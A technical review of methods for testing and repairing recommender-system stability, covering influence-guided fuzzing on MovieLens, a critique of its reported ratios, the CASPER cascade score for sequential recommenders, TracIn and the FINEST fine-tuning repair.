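### Rating a film and causing its recommendation

The scores record only that two things occur together, such as user 1 having rated A and A being on user 3's list. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audit measures based on associations in existing data from those based on interventions, in which the auditor changes something and looks at the result. It defines stability, an interventional measure, as how sensitive a user's recommendations are to other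 users changing their ratings. An influence score uses an association to guess the result of an intervention.

Eskandanian, Sonboli and Mobasher (2019), in *Power of the Few*, measure a user's influence directly by deleting the user, retraining, and adding up how much everyone else's top-ten list changes. The same test on the four users in the example gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, compared with influence scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1. Deleting user 1 changes user 2's recommendation from B to D, but users 3 and 4 keep A because user 2 also gave it five stars. AMU would still pick the right user, but the scores overstate each user's influence.

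User 1's score even includes user 4, who has no connection to user 1. Mohan, Keller and Ramakrishnan (2006), in *Scouts, Promoters, and Connectors*, show that each prediction in a nearest-neighbour recommender combines paths of three ratings. User 3 reaches A through user 3's own rating of B (the scout), user 1's rating of B (the connector) and user 1's rating of A (the promoter). No such path leads from user 4 to A, because user 4 has no film in common with anyone who rated A. The system recommended A to user 4 only because of A's overall average.

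Deleting one user at a time can also miss influence, however. Deleting user 2 alone changes nothing, but deleting users 1 and 2 together removes A from the data and changes both remaining lists. User 2's influence score of 2 counted those two lists. Single deletions identify only users whose support for a recommendation is indispensable, whereas a co-occurrence score counts everyone who might be supporting it. The cruder score can therefore be more useful to a tester who plans to change many ratings together.

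Real data give such shortcuts mixed support. Eskandanian and colleagues trained regression trees to predict measured influence from eight features of a user, on film, job and book data. The feature closest to the user score, the average overlap between the user's rated items and other people's lists, accounted for 1% to 19% of the trees' improvement in prediction. In user-based recommenders, the number of other users who had the person among their nearest neighbours accounted for 51% to 95%. In matrix factorisation, the most important feature was how densely other users clustered around the person, and on the film data the most influential users had few others near them. Overlap might still predict well on its own, since the trees divide the improvement among related features. But the results suggest that a tester who knows the algorithm can find a better score than overlap.

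A 2005 study by Rashid, Karypis and Riedl had more encouraging results. *Removing Bad Influence*, by Meister, Wegmeth and colleagues, reports that the study predicted measured user influence from a few simple heuristics, with a squared correlation of 0.94 for a user-based recommender and 0.99 for an item-based one. Rashid and colleagues fitted their prediction formula to influence they had measured by leaving users out, whereas Shriver and colleagues do not calibrate their scores against measured influence.

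Calibration is practical on a small dataset. Deleting each of the 943 MovieLens users in turn and retraining would take about 31 hours, at two minutes per run. Meister and colleagues did this for every user in five datasets, though they measured the change in the accuracy of other users' recommendations, not the change in the lists themselves. They still describe the analysis as computationally demanding and hope heuristics can replace it.

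Co-occurrence is likely to mislead most when a few popular films fill most of the lists. Everyone who has rated one of those films then gets a high user score, whether or not the rating had any effect. Common attributes also get inflated scores. If half the catalogue is drama, about half of a random set of recommendations will be drama too, so the genre will score highly even if the recommender uses no genre data. Three of the four systems in the 2019 study used none. Dividing an attribute's share of the recommendations by its share of the catalogue would remove this distortion.

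The user score also reflects the effect of a person's existing ratings, which may differ from the effect of adding a few more. Suppose someone has given 500 films four stars each. Adding a five-star rating for another film lowers their cosine similarity to users who have not seen that film by only 0.16%. For someone with 20 such ratings, the drop is 3.7%. AMU tends to choose the user with more ratings, whose new rating may reach more people but barely changes any existing similarity.

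None of these errors can make a stable system fail the test, because the result comes from retraining the target. With a poor score, the tester wastes retrainings and may miss an instability.

### Updating the scores

Each heuristic computes its scores once and uses them to choose its whole modification set, even though every edit changes the data used to compute those scores. For example, if RMU removes user 1's rating of A, recounting with the edited ratings and the old lists gives user 1 a score of 1, behind users 2 and 3 with 2 each. RMU would still take its next rating from user 1.

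*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) studies how to find the group of records whose removal most changes a result in linear regression. Scoring every record once against the full dataset can fail when effects cancel, so that removing two records together does less than removing one of them. An adaptive method refits the model after each removal and scores the remaining records again. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this method finds the best pair in cases of cancellation where scoring once fails. Similarly, in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, Holme, Kim and colleagues found that removing the most connected points in a network often did more harm when they recalculated the ranking after each removal.

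Greedy selection, which builds a set one record at a time and never revises a choice, may lose little in practice. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) compares it with the exact optimum on datasets from economics, biology, statistics and machine learning. The greedy sets often contained different records from the optimal sets but usually had almost as much influence. The exception was data from a trial in Mongolia, where greedy selection continued to fall short as the sets grew. These results are all for regression, and a recommender's top-k lists may not respond in the same way.

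Updating the scores could even make ALI less effective. If film C gains one rating in the example, E becomes the least influential item and receives the next rating. On MovieLens, an updated ALI would spread its budget over many obscure films and might never give any of them enough ratings to become influential. ALI can make one film influential only because it keeps using the original scores.

A tester who wants fresh scores after each change can recount from the edited ratings and the old lists without retraining. Getting new lists as well means retraining after every edit, which raises the retraining time for 100 sets of ten ratings from a little over three to about 33 hours. If the budget allows only one edit, the scores don't need updating.

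### Combining users and films

Each score covers one kind of aspect, but the damage usually depends on a combination. In the example, deleting user 1's rating of B removes that film from user 2's list, while deleting user 1's rating of C changes nothing. The user score doesn't distinguish between the two ratings, so RMU has a one-in-three chance of wasting its edit on C.

If the most influential user in the full MovieLens dataset has rated 500 films, AMU still has to choose at random from 1,182 films and five rating values, or 5,910 possible additions. That is far fewer than the 7.4 million possible across the whole dataset, but trying them all would take about eight days. If only a few do any damage, a hundred random choices will probably miss them.

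Shriver and colleagues propose, as future work, hybrid scores that would cover several kinds of aspect at once. For nearest-neighbour systems, Mohan and colleagues had already found a way to score single ratings. In their item-based version, the influence of a path between two films depends on how similar the films are and on how much that similarity would change without the user who connects them. The paths behind a prediction have shares of influence that add up to 1, and Mohan and colleagues used these shares to divide the credit or blame for the prediction's accuracy among the ratings. A tester could add up the shares over the recommended films to rank every rating in the dataset, but would need to know that the target is a nearest-neighbour system and how it computes similarity.

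## What the MovieLens experiment showed

In 2019 Shriver and colleagues tested their six heuristics on four film recommenders. Guided additions did far more damage than random ones on two of the recommenders, only a little more on a third, and less on the fourth. The experiment is still the main evidence for influence-guided fuzzing, but the published figures give good reason to doubt its most striking number.

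### How the experiment worked

Shriver and colleagues tested a user-based recommender (User-User), an item-based one (Item-Item), FunkSVD, and LightFM, which learns latent factors from the films' genres as well as the ratings. They trained all four on MovieLens 100k, and each produced a list of ten films for every user.

For each combination of recommender, heuristic and budget (1, 10 or 100 ratings), the researchers generated 100 modification sets and retrained the recommender on each. They averaged TopOut, the share of users whose former top film had dropped off their list. They did the same for three baselines that added random ratings, removed random ratings, or changed random ratings to one star. That makes 10,800 retrainings, or at least 15 days of computing on one machine.

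They report most results as a ratio, dividing the average TopOut for a heuristic by the average for random edits of the same type. A ratio of 10 means that ten times as many users lost their top film as with random edits. They used Welch's t-test to check whether differences could be due to chance. This test compares two averages without assuming that both sets of results are equally spread out.

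Choosing the ratings took very little of the computing time. A random set of ten additions took 0.6 seconds to generate, and AMU, ALI and AMR took between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds. AMA took about three seconds because it adds up genre scores for every film. Retraining took over two minutes, so a guided search takes almost the same time as a random search with the same number of trials.

### Results for each recommender

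On User-User, three heuristics beat random edits for at least one budget. The best result came from AMR, which adds ratings to films whose average is close to the most influential rating value. A single AMR rating caused 128 times as much instability as a single random one. Shriver and colleagues don't give the percentages behind this ratio, but ten random additions made 0.3% of users lose their top film. If one random addition has a tenth of that effect, one AMR rating made about 4% of users, or 36 people, lose theirs.

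With FunkSVD, ten ratings added by AMR removed the top film from 44% of users' lists, over 40,000 times the figure for ten random ratings. Shriver and colleagues include this result in their introduction. ALI, which adds ratings to the least-rated film, also beat random additions when adding 10 or 100 ratings, but only AMR did so with a single rating.

AMU, ALI and AMR did about as much damage to LightFM as random additions. AMA, which gives low ratings to the film with the most influential genres, did 1.3 times as much damage as random additions with ten ratings and 3.2 times as much with a hundred.

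Adding ratings worked poorly on Item-Item, whichever heuristic chose them. Removing ratings from the most influential user (RMU) caused 6.3 times as much instability as random removals, and changing that user's ratings to one star (CMU) caused 13.4 times as much as random changes. RMU also beat random with a budget of ten ratings, but CMU did so only with the full budget of 100.

### Testing without knowing the algorithm

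Shriver and colleagues also tested the portfolio, which divides its budget among the four heuristics that add ratings. The table gives the average share of users who lost their top film.

| Recommender | Ratings added | Random | Portfolio | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-User | 10 | 0.297% | 3.560% | 12 |
| User-User | 100 | 3.129% | 25.779% | 8.2 |
| Item-Item | 10 | 0.238% | 0.024% | 0.10 |
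| Item-Item | 100 | 2.668% | 0.865% | 0.32 |
| FunkSVD | 10 | 0.001% | 13.072% | about 12,000 |
| FunkSVD | 100 | 5.345% | 76.898% | 14 |
| LightFM | 10 | 1.147% | 1.245% | 1.1 |
| LightFM | 100 | 1.093% | 1.768% | 1.6 |

The portfolio worked well on User-User and FunkSVD even though it used no information about the algorithm. But because it split the budget, it removed the top film for only 13% of FunkSVD's users with ten ratings, compared with 44% for AMR alone.

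On Item-Item, the portfolio was worse than random. With ten additions it did about a tenth of the damage.

### The 40,000-fold ratio

The largest ratio that Shriver and colleagues report depends on a very small baseline, which they don't discuss. With ten random additions, FunkSVD's average instability was 0.000011. Each average covers 943 users and 100 modification sets, or 94,300 lists, and one list in 94,300 is 0.0000106. So across all 100 random trials, one user lost their top film once.

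If two users had lost theirs, the ratio would have halved to about 20,000. If none had, the ratio would have been undefined, and Shriver and colleagues would have plotted the result with an asterisk, as they did for other baselines of zero. Even the one loss may not reflect anything the system learned, because a random rating sometimes falls on the user's top film and makes it ineligible for that user's list. This should happen about 0.6 times in 1,000 random additions.

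The portfolio results show the same problem. When the budget rose from ten ratings to a hundred, the share of FunkSVD users who lost their top film went up from 13% to 77%, but the ratio fell from about 12,000 to 14. The ratio fell only because the random baseline was no longer close to zero.

The baseline for ten additions may also have been unusually low by chance. A hundred random additions displaced the top film for 5.3% of users. If the effect were proportional to the number of additions, ten would have displaced it for about 0.5%, and AMR's advantage would be about 80-fold.

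A single obscure film could explain the jump if it was at the top of nearly everyone's list and one new rating was usually enough to remove it. A random addition has a 1 in 1,682 chance of being for that film. With a hundred sets of ten additions, there is a 55% chance that no set would include the film, giving an average near zero. With a hundred sets of a hundred additions, about six sets would include it, giving an average of around 5%.

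The results for each modification set could confirm this explanation, but the averages can't. If the explanation is right, a handful of sets caused nearly all the damage from random additions. A tester could also run more random trials. Two thousand sets of ten would take about three days and should include such a film about a dozen times.

AMR clearly beat random additions on FunkSVD, whatever the true ratio is. Ten added ratings changed the top film for 44% of users, which is a serious problem for a developer even without a comparison to random additions.

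### Films with few ratings

FunkSVD may well have recommended films that hardly anyone had rated. Its most influential rating value was 5.0, meaning more of its recommended films averaged close to five stars than close to any other whole number. In this dataset, films with such high averages tend to have few ratings. *using pandas on the movielens dataset* (2013), a programming tutorial, ranks the films by average rating, and the top three have perfect averages from only one or two ratings each.

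A single new rating can greatly change such an average. If a film has one five-star rating, adding a one-star rating lowers its average from 5 to 3. If a film has 200 ratings averaging 4.5 stars, the same rating lowers its average by less than 0.02. AMR may therefore have worked because it found films with few ratings, not because an average near five stars is influential in itself.

A single AMR rating had a larger effect on FunkSVD than a random one, but a single ALI rating did not, even though ALI also chooses a film with very few ratings. Having few ratings was therefore probably not enough to produce the larger effect, and the film may also have had to be on people's lists already. A better control would add ratings to random films that have as few ratings as the ones AMR chose. A developer could also test whether stopping FunkSVD from recommending films with fewer than, say, 20 ratings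 removes the instability.

User-User's most influential value was 1.0, at the other end of the scale. Many of the films it recommended apparently averaged about one star, which is odd for a recommender and would be worth investigating before any fuzzing.

AMR also had an advantage because Shriver and colleagues chose its tolerance based on how much instability it caused, while random additions have no setting to tune. Tuning is unlikely to account for a 128-fold difference, but it could have inflated the smaller differences. A tester could check this by choosing the tolerance on one dataset and measuring the instability on another.

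### Retraining noise in LightFM

LightFM's random baseline may be mostly retraining noise, since it stayed at about 1.1% when the budget rose from ten ratings to a hundred. *Source code for lightfm.lightfm*, published by Lyst, the fashion company that released LightFM, shows that the program gives its factors random starting values and shuffles the ratings before each pass through them. Unless the user supplies a seed, these random choices differ from run to run and could produce the noise.

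*Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) and *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) both describe how other recommenders can also give different recommendations when only the seed changes. But FunkSVD had almost no noise in the 2019 experiment. After ten random additions and a retraining, 94,299 of 94,300 top films stayed on their lists.

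Noise alone is unlikely to explain AMA's advantage on LightFM, because it affected both guided and random trials and each average covers 100 retrainings. But noise does distort the ratio between AMA's effect and that of random additions. If random additions had no real effect and the whole baseline is noise, AMA's ten ratings changed the top film for an extra 0.3% of users, and its hundred ratings did so for an extra 2.4%. The reported ratios of 1.3 and 3.2 would then be poor measures of how much better AMA is than random additions.

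This also makes ratios hard to compare between recommenders. FunkSVD's ratio was very large partly because its baseline had almost no noise, and LightFM's may have been small partly because its baseline was nearly all noise. Shriver and colleagues could have measured the noise by retraining LightFM 100 times on unchanged ratings, which would have taken a little over three hours.

### Unequal comparisons

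AMA always adds low ratings, while its random baseline adds ratings from one to five stars. Some of AMA's advantage may therefore come from the low ratings rather than its choice of film.

In LightFM, the effect of a low rating depends on the training objective. According to a change log on PyUp, a site that tracks Python software, LightFM's ranking objectives treat every value above zero as a positive signal. Shriver and colleagues don't say which objective they used or whether they converted the ratings. If they used a ranking objective with the original star ratings, LightFM treated one star the same as five. The difference in ratings would then not have affected the comparison, but AMA would have been promoting the film it was supposed to push down.

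A fairer baseline would give one-star ratings to random films. Another would give them all to one random film, since AMA also uses its whole budget on a single film. If AMA beat both, its choice of film would be the likely reason.

The baselines for removals and changes are also unclear. Shriver and colleagues write that they compared each heuristic with random edits of the same type, but they ran the t-tests against random additions, and the caption of their results chart lists random additions as the baseline throughout. An RMU result could therefore be significant because removing ratings has a different effect from adding them, even if the choice of user made no difference. Rerunning the tests against random removals and random changes would resolve this ambiguity without retraining.

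They also made 72 comparisons (six heuristics, three budgets and four recommenders) and counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.05. Even if guidance had no effect, three or four would count as significant by chance. This matters little for the largest effects, but a ratio as small as 1.3 needs a stricter threshold or a repeat of the experiment.

### Matching the influence model to the algorithm

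Shriver and colleagues conclude on their poster that guidance works best when the influence model matches the recommendation algorithm. The clearest evidence comes from AMA, which relies on genres. It beat random additions on LightFM, the only one of the four recommenders that used genres, but was ineffective on the other three.

This may be because LightFM represents a film by adding together the lists of learned numbers for its features. If a film is both a comedy and a thriller, a new rating for it can change the numbers for both genres, and so the predictions for every other comedy and thriller.

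AMA may simply favour films with many genres, though, because it adds up the genres' scores. A tester could check this by comparing it with a heuristic that chooses randomly among films with as many genres. A more direct test would be to run AMA on LightFM with and without genre data, since LightFM without it is an ordinary matrix-factorisation recommender. If AMA's advantage disappeared without genre data, the advantage probably came from the match between AMA and the algorithm.

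For the other recommenders, the evidence is weaker because the explanations came after the results. Shriver and colleagues suggest that AMR worked on User-User and FunkSVD because their most influential rating values were at the ends of the scale. For Item-Item and LightFM, where AMR did poorly, the values were nearer the middle. A tester can check where these values fall before retraining anything, but four recommenders are too few to establish a rule.

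An algorithm's name is also not a reliable guide to which heuristic will work on it. On Item-Item, which compares films, the item-influence heuristic ALI failed, while RMU and CMU, which choose ratings by user influence, succeeded. Shriver and colleagues conjecture that in Item-Item and FunkSVD, the values of the ratings matter more than the relationships between users or items.

Heuristics that suit a system poorly can mislead a tester as well as waste effort. In the 100 portfolio trials with ten additions, Item-Item's users lost their top film 23 times in total, compared with 224 times in the random trials. The heuristics probably steered ratings away from where they would have had an effect. ALI, for example, adds its share of the ratings to an obscure film that may have little connection to any other. A tester who ran only the portfolio would have thought Item-Item about ten times as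 stable as random testing showed, and would have missed its weakness to changed ratings.

### Later work

No other research group appears to have published a replication. Shriver's master's thesis, *Assessing the Quality and Stability of Recommender Systems* (2018), describes an earlier version of the work, but it also used MovieLens data and so is not independent evidence. Shriver and colleagues warn that results from one dataset may not hold for others.

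Later researchers have cited the experiment mainly in work on making recommenders more robust. *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021), on training with unreliable signals such as clicks, cites it. So does *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a survey of defences against fake users and accidental data errors. The survey formally defines a recommender as robust if no change to the training data up to a given size alters its performance on test data by more than a set amount.

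The closest thing to independent support comes from Oh and colleagues, whose CASPER method also found training records that did more damage than randomly chosen ones. But CASPER relies on the order of training updates, so its success supports the general idea of guided search but does not test the 2019 heuristics. Lavoura and colleagues found a user-based recommender more stable than a matrix-factorisation one, the same order as User-User and FunkSVD in the portfolio results. However, their measure was based on accuracy, and they describe their results as preliminary.

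## Tracing dependencies between training records

The 2019 influence scores do not account for when each rating arrived. Many newer systems, called sequential recommenders, read a user's history in order to predict the next item, so the dates affect their predictions. Oh and colleagues built the search method CASPER for these systems, using the order of the training records as its surrogate. CASPER uses the dated records and the maximum length of history that the recommender reads, but not the recommender's parameters, gradients or recommendations.

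The effect of a changed record builds up over the training updates that follow it, so changing an early record should do more damage if training goes through the data in date order. Oh and colleagues tested this on LatentCross, a recurrent network (one that reads a history step by step) that YouTube has used. They deleted one interaction, retrained with the same random choices, and repeated the test ten times. Rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical lists, averaged 0.856 when they deleted a random user's first interaction, 0.961 when they deleted a random user's last, and 0.934 when they deleted any interaction at random.

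### Building the graph

CASPER makes every interaction a node in a graph. It draws an arrow from each interaction to the same user's next one, and another to the next interaction that anyone has with the same item. An interaction's cascading score is the number of nodes reachable from it along the arrows, including itself.

Suppose a dataset holds six check-ins, numbered by date.

| Check-in | User | Place | Same user's next | Same place's next | Score |
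|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Café | 3 | none | 4 |
| 2 | Ben | Museum | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | Ana | Museum | none | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Cara | Museum | 6 | none | 2 |
| 5 | Ben | Park | none | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | Cara | Park | none | none | 1 |

Arrows lead from check-in 2 to 3 and 5, from 3 to 4, and from both 4 and 5 to 6. That makes five nodes, counting check-in 2 itself. Check-in 1 is older but reaches only 3, 4 and 6, so CASPER perturbs check-in 2. Check-in 1 still reaches Cara's visit to the park, although Ana has never been there.

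An interaction always scores higher than the ones it points to, because its score includes everything they reach plus the interaction itself. The top score therefore belongs to an interaction with no incoming arrow. CASPER saves time by scoring only those interactions, which are 1 and 2 in the example.

The score counts how many records a change could reach but doesn't measure how strongly it would affect them. In a large, densely connected dataset, an early record can probably reach nearly every later one, so the score may reflect little more than the record's date. Deleting the oldest record in the dataset would be a useful control. The closest test by Oh and colleagues used the first interaction of a random user, which may not be an early record because the user may have joined late.

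### Deleting one check-in

The main test used 192,602 check-ins by 2,106 users at 5,597 places on Foursquare, a service where people record the places they visit. Besides LatentCross, Oh and colleagues tested an LSTM (an older recurrent network), JODIE (which uses recurrent networks for both users and items) and TiSASRec (which weighs all the items in a history at once). The table gives the rank-biased overlap after one deletion, so lower numbers mean more damage.

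| How the deleted check-in was chosen | LatentCross | JODIE | TiSASRec | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.9335 | 0.8316 | 0.9117 | 0.7799 |
| A random user's first | 0.8563 | 0.8211 | 0.8776 | 0.7876 |
| A random user's last | 0.9608 | 0.8420 | 0.8515 | 0.7763 |
| TracIn | 0.9625 | 0.8713 | 0.8545 | 0.7733 |
| Rev.Adv. (earliest) | 0.7403 | 0.7185 | 0.8911 | 0.7787 |
| CASPER | 0.6662 | 0.7896 | 0.8450 | 0.7709 |

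TracIn estimates influence from gradients. Rev.Adv. generates a fake user for an attack. This version deletes the first check-in of the real user most similar to the fake one.

The study describes these figures as averages of three repetitions. But three of the LatentCross figures match those from the ten-repetition test to four decimal places, so the number of repetitions may vary.

Oh and colleagues note that two randomly shuffled lists score about 0.5, but with their formula and the recommended p of 0.9, two random orderings of 5,597 places would score about 0.002. A score near 0.5 results when every depth counts equally, so the published scores probably describe the entire ranking more than its top. On the scale where shuffled lists score 0.5, CASPER moved LatentCross's lists two thirds of the way from unchanged to shuffled, while a random deletion moved them 13% of the way.

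CASPER's advantage was much smaller on the other recommenders. On the LSTM, all six methods scored within 0.017 of one another. Almost any deletion seems to change the course of the LSTM's training, much as one-bit changes did in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, so choosing the record more carefully makes little difference. On TiSASRec, CASPER did only slightly more damage than deleting a random user's last check-in. Deleting the last check-in also did more damage than deleting the first, the opposite of what the cascade explanation predicts. On JODIE, Rev.Adv. did more damage than CASPER.

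When Oh and colleagues replaced the place in one check-in instead of deleting the check-in, the gap between random and CASPER-chosen check-ins was wider. LatentCross scored 0.9493 after a random replacement. When CASPER chose the check-in, the score fell to 0.6065 with a random new place and to 0.5193 with the least popular place, which is close to the score for a shuffled list. Under the same three conditions, JODIE scored 0.9414, 0.6691 and 0.5228, while the LSTM again hardly changed, scoring 0.7795, 0.7665 and 0.7615. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unpopular place most changes what the model learns about the user. But on LatentCross, the most popular place also lowered the score more than a random one did, to 0.5435.

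All these results compare CASPER's single choice with an average random choice. The study does not report how CASPER compares with the worst of a hundred random deletions, which would matter to a tester who can run a hundred retrainings.

### Why TracIn was a poor guide

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn to find the training records that helped or harmed a particular prediction. It uses checkpoints, copies of the model's parameters saved during training:

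TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

Here z is a training record, z′ is the prediction, wᵢ is the set of parameters at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the training step size there. The loss ℓ measures the model's error, and ∇ℓ is its gradient. If the gradients for z and z′ point in similar directions, a training step on z also reduces the error on z′.

TracIn works well for its intended purpose. Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in a training set and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for either influence functions or another method.

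It had mixed results as a guide to instability. Its choice of record did more damage than a random choice on TiSASRec, but less on JODIE and LatentCross. One likely reason is that the loss depends on how well the model predicts the item the user chose next. A record can strongly affect that prediction while hardly changing the order of the other 5,596 items, or the reverse.

TracIn also gives a record credit only for the training steps that use it, whereas the damage CASPER looks for happens in the steps after the changed one. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that TracIn treats the training set as fixed, while earlier methods define influence by changing the set. The checkpoint version of TracIn also ignores the order in which training used the records. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement, because another training run would use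 a different order.

### Sequence caps and shuffled batches

The LSTM and TiSASRec read only the latest 50 interactions of each user, so CASPER leaves older ones out of their graph. Foursquare users average about 82 training check-ins, and this limit removes at least 39% of the total. On LastFM, a dataset of 1.3 million music plays by 980 users, it would leave only about 4%. The oldest records would otherwise have had the longest chains after them. Oh and colleagues say CASPER worked better on JODIE and LatentCross because those models have no such limit.

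Many training programs shuffle records into random batches, so an old record may be used late and a new one early. An altered record still affects every later update, but its date no longer shows how many updates will follow. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that CASPER may choose poorly for models that do not train in date order.

Tan, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training*, adapted the cascading score to random batches:

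C = 1 + T − t + (b/m) Σ (1 + T − l)

T is the maximum history length, and t is the interaction's position in its own user's history. The sum covers other users' interactions with the same item, where l is each interaction's position in that other user's history. The batch size b divided by the number of users m approximates the chance that two users' histories share a batch. With 128 histories per batch and the 6,040 users of MovieLens 1M, that chance is about 2%. If 100 other people watched a film halfway through histories of 200, their interactions add about 214 to the score of a user's interaction with that film, compared with 200 for being first in the user's own history.

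Larger changes can make recent records more important than early ones. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* reports removing ten interactions from every user instead of one from the whole dataset. On MovieLens 1M, removing everyone's last ten cut the accuracy of SASRec, a relative of TiSASRec, by 56%, while removing the first ten had almost no effect. On a scale where identical lists score 1, overlap with the original lists was 0.08 after removing the last ten and 0.40 after removing the first ten. Changing only the random seed gave 0.55. The experiment removed about 6% of the dataset, including everyone's most recent tastes, so its result can differ from CASPER's without contradicting it.

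### Users with poor recommendations

Oh and colleagues also compared users by how accurately LatentCross predicted their next item. Top-ten lists changed more for the fifth of users with the least accurate predictions than for the fifth with the most accurate. On Foursquare, this happened with every method of choosing the deletion, not only CASPER. They cite an earlier finding that removing one training record from a classifier mostly affects its low-confidence predictions. Recommenders may behave similarly if they give nearly equal scores to the candidate items of a user whose choices they predict poorly, because small shifts in the scores then reorder the items.

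A tester can look for such groups directly by deleting data in blocks. Salmeron and Arévalo (2026), in *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems*, sorted the users and films of MovieLens 100k into 12 clusters each. Deleting each user cluster, each film cluster and each combination of the two in turn takes 168 retrainings, compared with 2,625 for deleting each user and film separately. They measured accuracy and the ranks of recommended items, and found that some groups of users depended much more than others on particular blocks. These results depend on how the clustering divides the data.

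### Repairing a recommender by fine-tuning

Once a test has found instability, the developer can try to remove it with further training. Oh and colleagues designed FINEST (2024) to do this for an already trained sequential recommender. It first saves the recommender's ranked list for every training example as a reference. Then, in each of 50 further passes through the data, it perturbs a random 1% of the interactions by deleting them, replacing their items or inserting new ones. The recommender learns to predict the next item from this altered data while keeping its lists close to the references.

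A penalty enforces the old order. Let s(k) be the current score of the item that was in place k on the reference list:

penalty = Σₖ₌₁ᴷ⁻¹ max(s(k+1) − s(k) + 0.1, 0) + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ max(s(k+K) − s(k) + 0.1, 0)

The first sum keeps neighbouring items in order, and the second keeps the next K items from overtaking the top K. If the third item scores 2.00 and the fourth 1.95, the first sum adds 0.05, because the third item's lead is 0.05 short of the required 0.1.

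Oh and colleagues then deleted 0.1% of the training interactions, chosen either at random or by CASPER. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the top-ten lists without and with FINEST. BERT4Rec is a recommender that learns by filling in hidden items in a user's history.

| Dataset | Recommender | Random deletions | CASPER deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | TiSASRec | 0.275 → 0.659 | 0.200 → 0.519 |
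| LastFM | BERT4Rec | 0.316 → 0.482 | 0.316 → 0.476 |
| LastFM | LSTM | 0.269 → 0.590 | 0.172 → 0.335 |
| Foursquare | TiSASRec | 0.273 → 0.651 | 0.284 → 0.650 |
| Foursquare | BERT4Rec | 0.354 → 0.508 | 0.357 → 0.506 |
| Foursquare | LSTM | 0.168 → 0.412 | 0.114 → 0.217 |

A similarity of 0.27 means roughly four of the ten items remain, and 0.65 means about eight. Even after the repair, the LSTM on Foursquare kept fewer than four when CASPER chose the deletions.

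Accuracy improved slightly. On LastFM, mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.154 to 0.164 for TiSASRec, from 0.158 to 0.168 for BERT4Rec and from 0.156 to 0.169 for the LSTM. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the perturbed records acting as extra training data. Perturbing a larger share of the records improved stability further but reduced accuracy.

The reference lists can also hold back changes that users would want. For example, Oh and colleagues say that a new user with very few interactions ought to get different recommendations when one of those interactions changes. Lavoura and colleagues found a similar trade-off between types of recommender. Their user-based system was more stable than the latent-factor models but adapted less to new data.

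### Whether the protection carries over

FINEST trains only on random perturbations, so the CASPER columns show whether its protection extends to records chosen in another way. On Foursquare, TiSASRec and BERT4Rec gained about as much against CASPER as against random deletions, but CASPER had done them no more damage than random deletions before FINEST was applied. The LSTM is a harder test because CASPER hurt it more than random deletions did, and its gain against CASPER was only about half its gain against random deletions.

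Some of the protection does not depend on the simulated perturbations. When Oh and colleagues removed them and kept the penalty, BERT4Rec on LastFM still got three quarters of the improvement against CASPER. When they kept the perturbations and removed the penalty, it got less than a third. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the recommendation lists stable, which is a reason to expect some protection against other kinds of search.

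CASPER, however, cannot adapt to a repair, because it chooses records from the data alone and so picks the same ones before and after fine-tuning. The 2019 influence scores use the recommender's current lists and could lead a tester to new weak points, but the FINEST experiments did not include them. A developer who repairs a system should therefore search it again with a surrogate that uses the repaired system's outputs.

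Tan and colleagues used their cascading score to guide the repair. During extra training, they added noise to the numbers that represent each item in a history, with more noise for items with low scores, which are mostly recent ones. Before the repair, on a dataset of video-game reviews, replacing the last item in each history cut SASRec's accuracy by 23.6%, while replacing the first or middle one cut it by less than 3%. After the repair, SASRec was more accurate with the last five items replaced than the ordinary model was with unaltered histories. On unaltered histories, noise guided by the cascading score raised accuracy by 37%, compared with 26% for equal noise on every item. These results measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether the rest of each recommendation list stayed the same.

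### Stabilising the list instead of the model

Nearly tied items can swap places even when a model's scores are stable. Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, address this by allowing a longer list. Suppose a page shows ten items, and the items ranked tenth and eleventh score 4.02 and 4.01. With a tolerance ε of 0.05, their inflated top-k method returns both. If retraining reverses the two, the old and new lists still have ten items in common.

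Liang and colleagues prove that, with this method, if deleting a single record moves the scores by less than ε for all but a fraction δ of records, the old and new lists share at least k items for all but that fraction. For the recommenders in the CASPER experiments, ε may have to be so large that the lists become too long to use. The guarantee also excludes the records that guided search is meant to find. With 100,000 ratings and a δ of 1%, up to 1,000 ratings could still cause a larger change.

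Another option is to combine a changeable score with a steadier anchor score. *Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability* (2026) tests this by adding noise to the learned scores and varying the anchor's weight. On one dataset with moderate noise, raising that weight from 0 to 0.75 reduced the rate of changes in the top-K selection from 37% to 11%. The experiment perturbed the scores directly, so it does not show how much the anchor would reduce the effect of a changed training record.

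### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer services use a large language model (LLM) to reorder a short list of candidates. The prompt contains the user's history and descriptions of the items, so a tester can perturb these inputs without retraining anything. Even the order in which the prompt lists the candidates can affect the resulting ranking.

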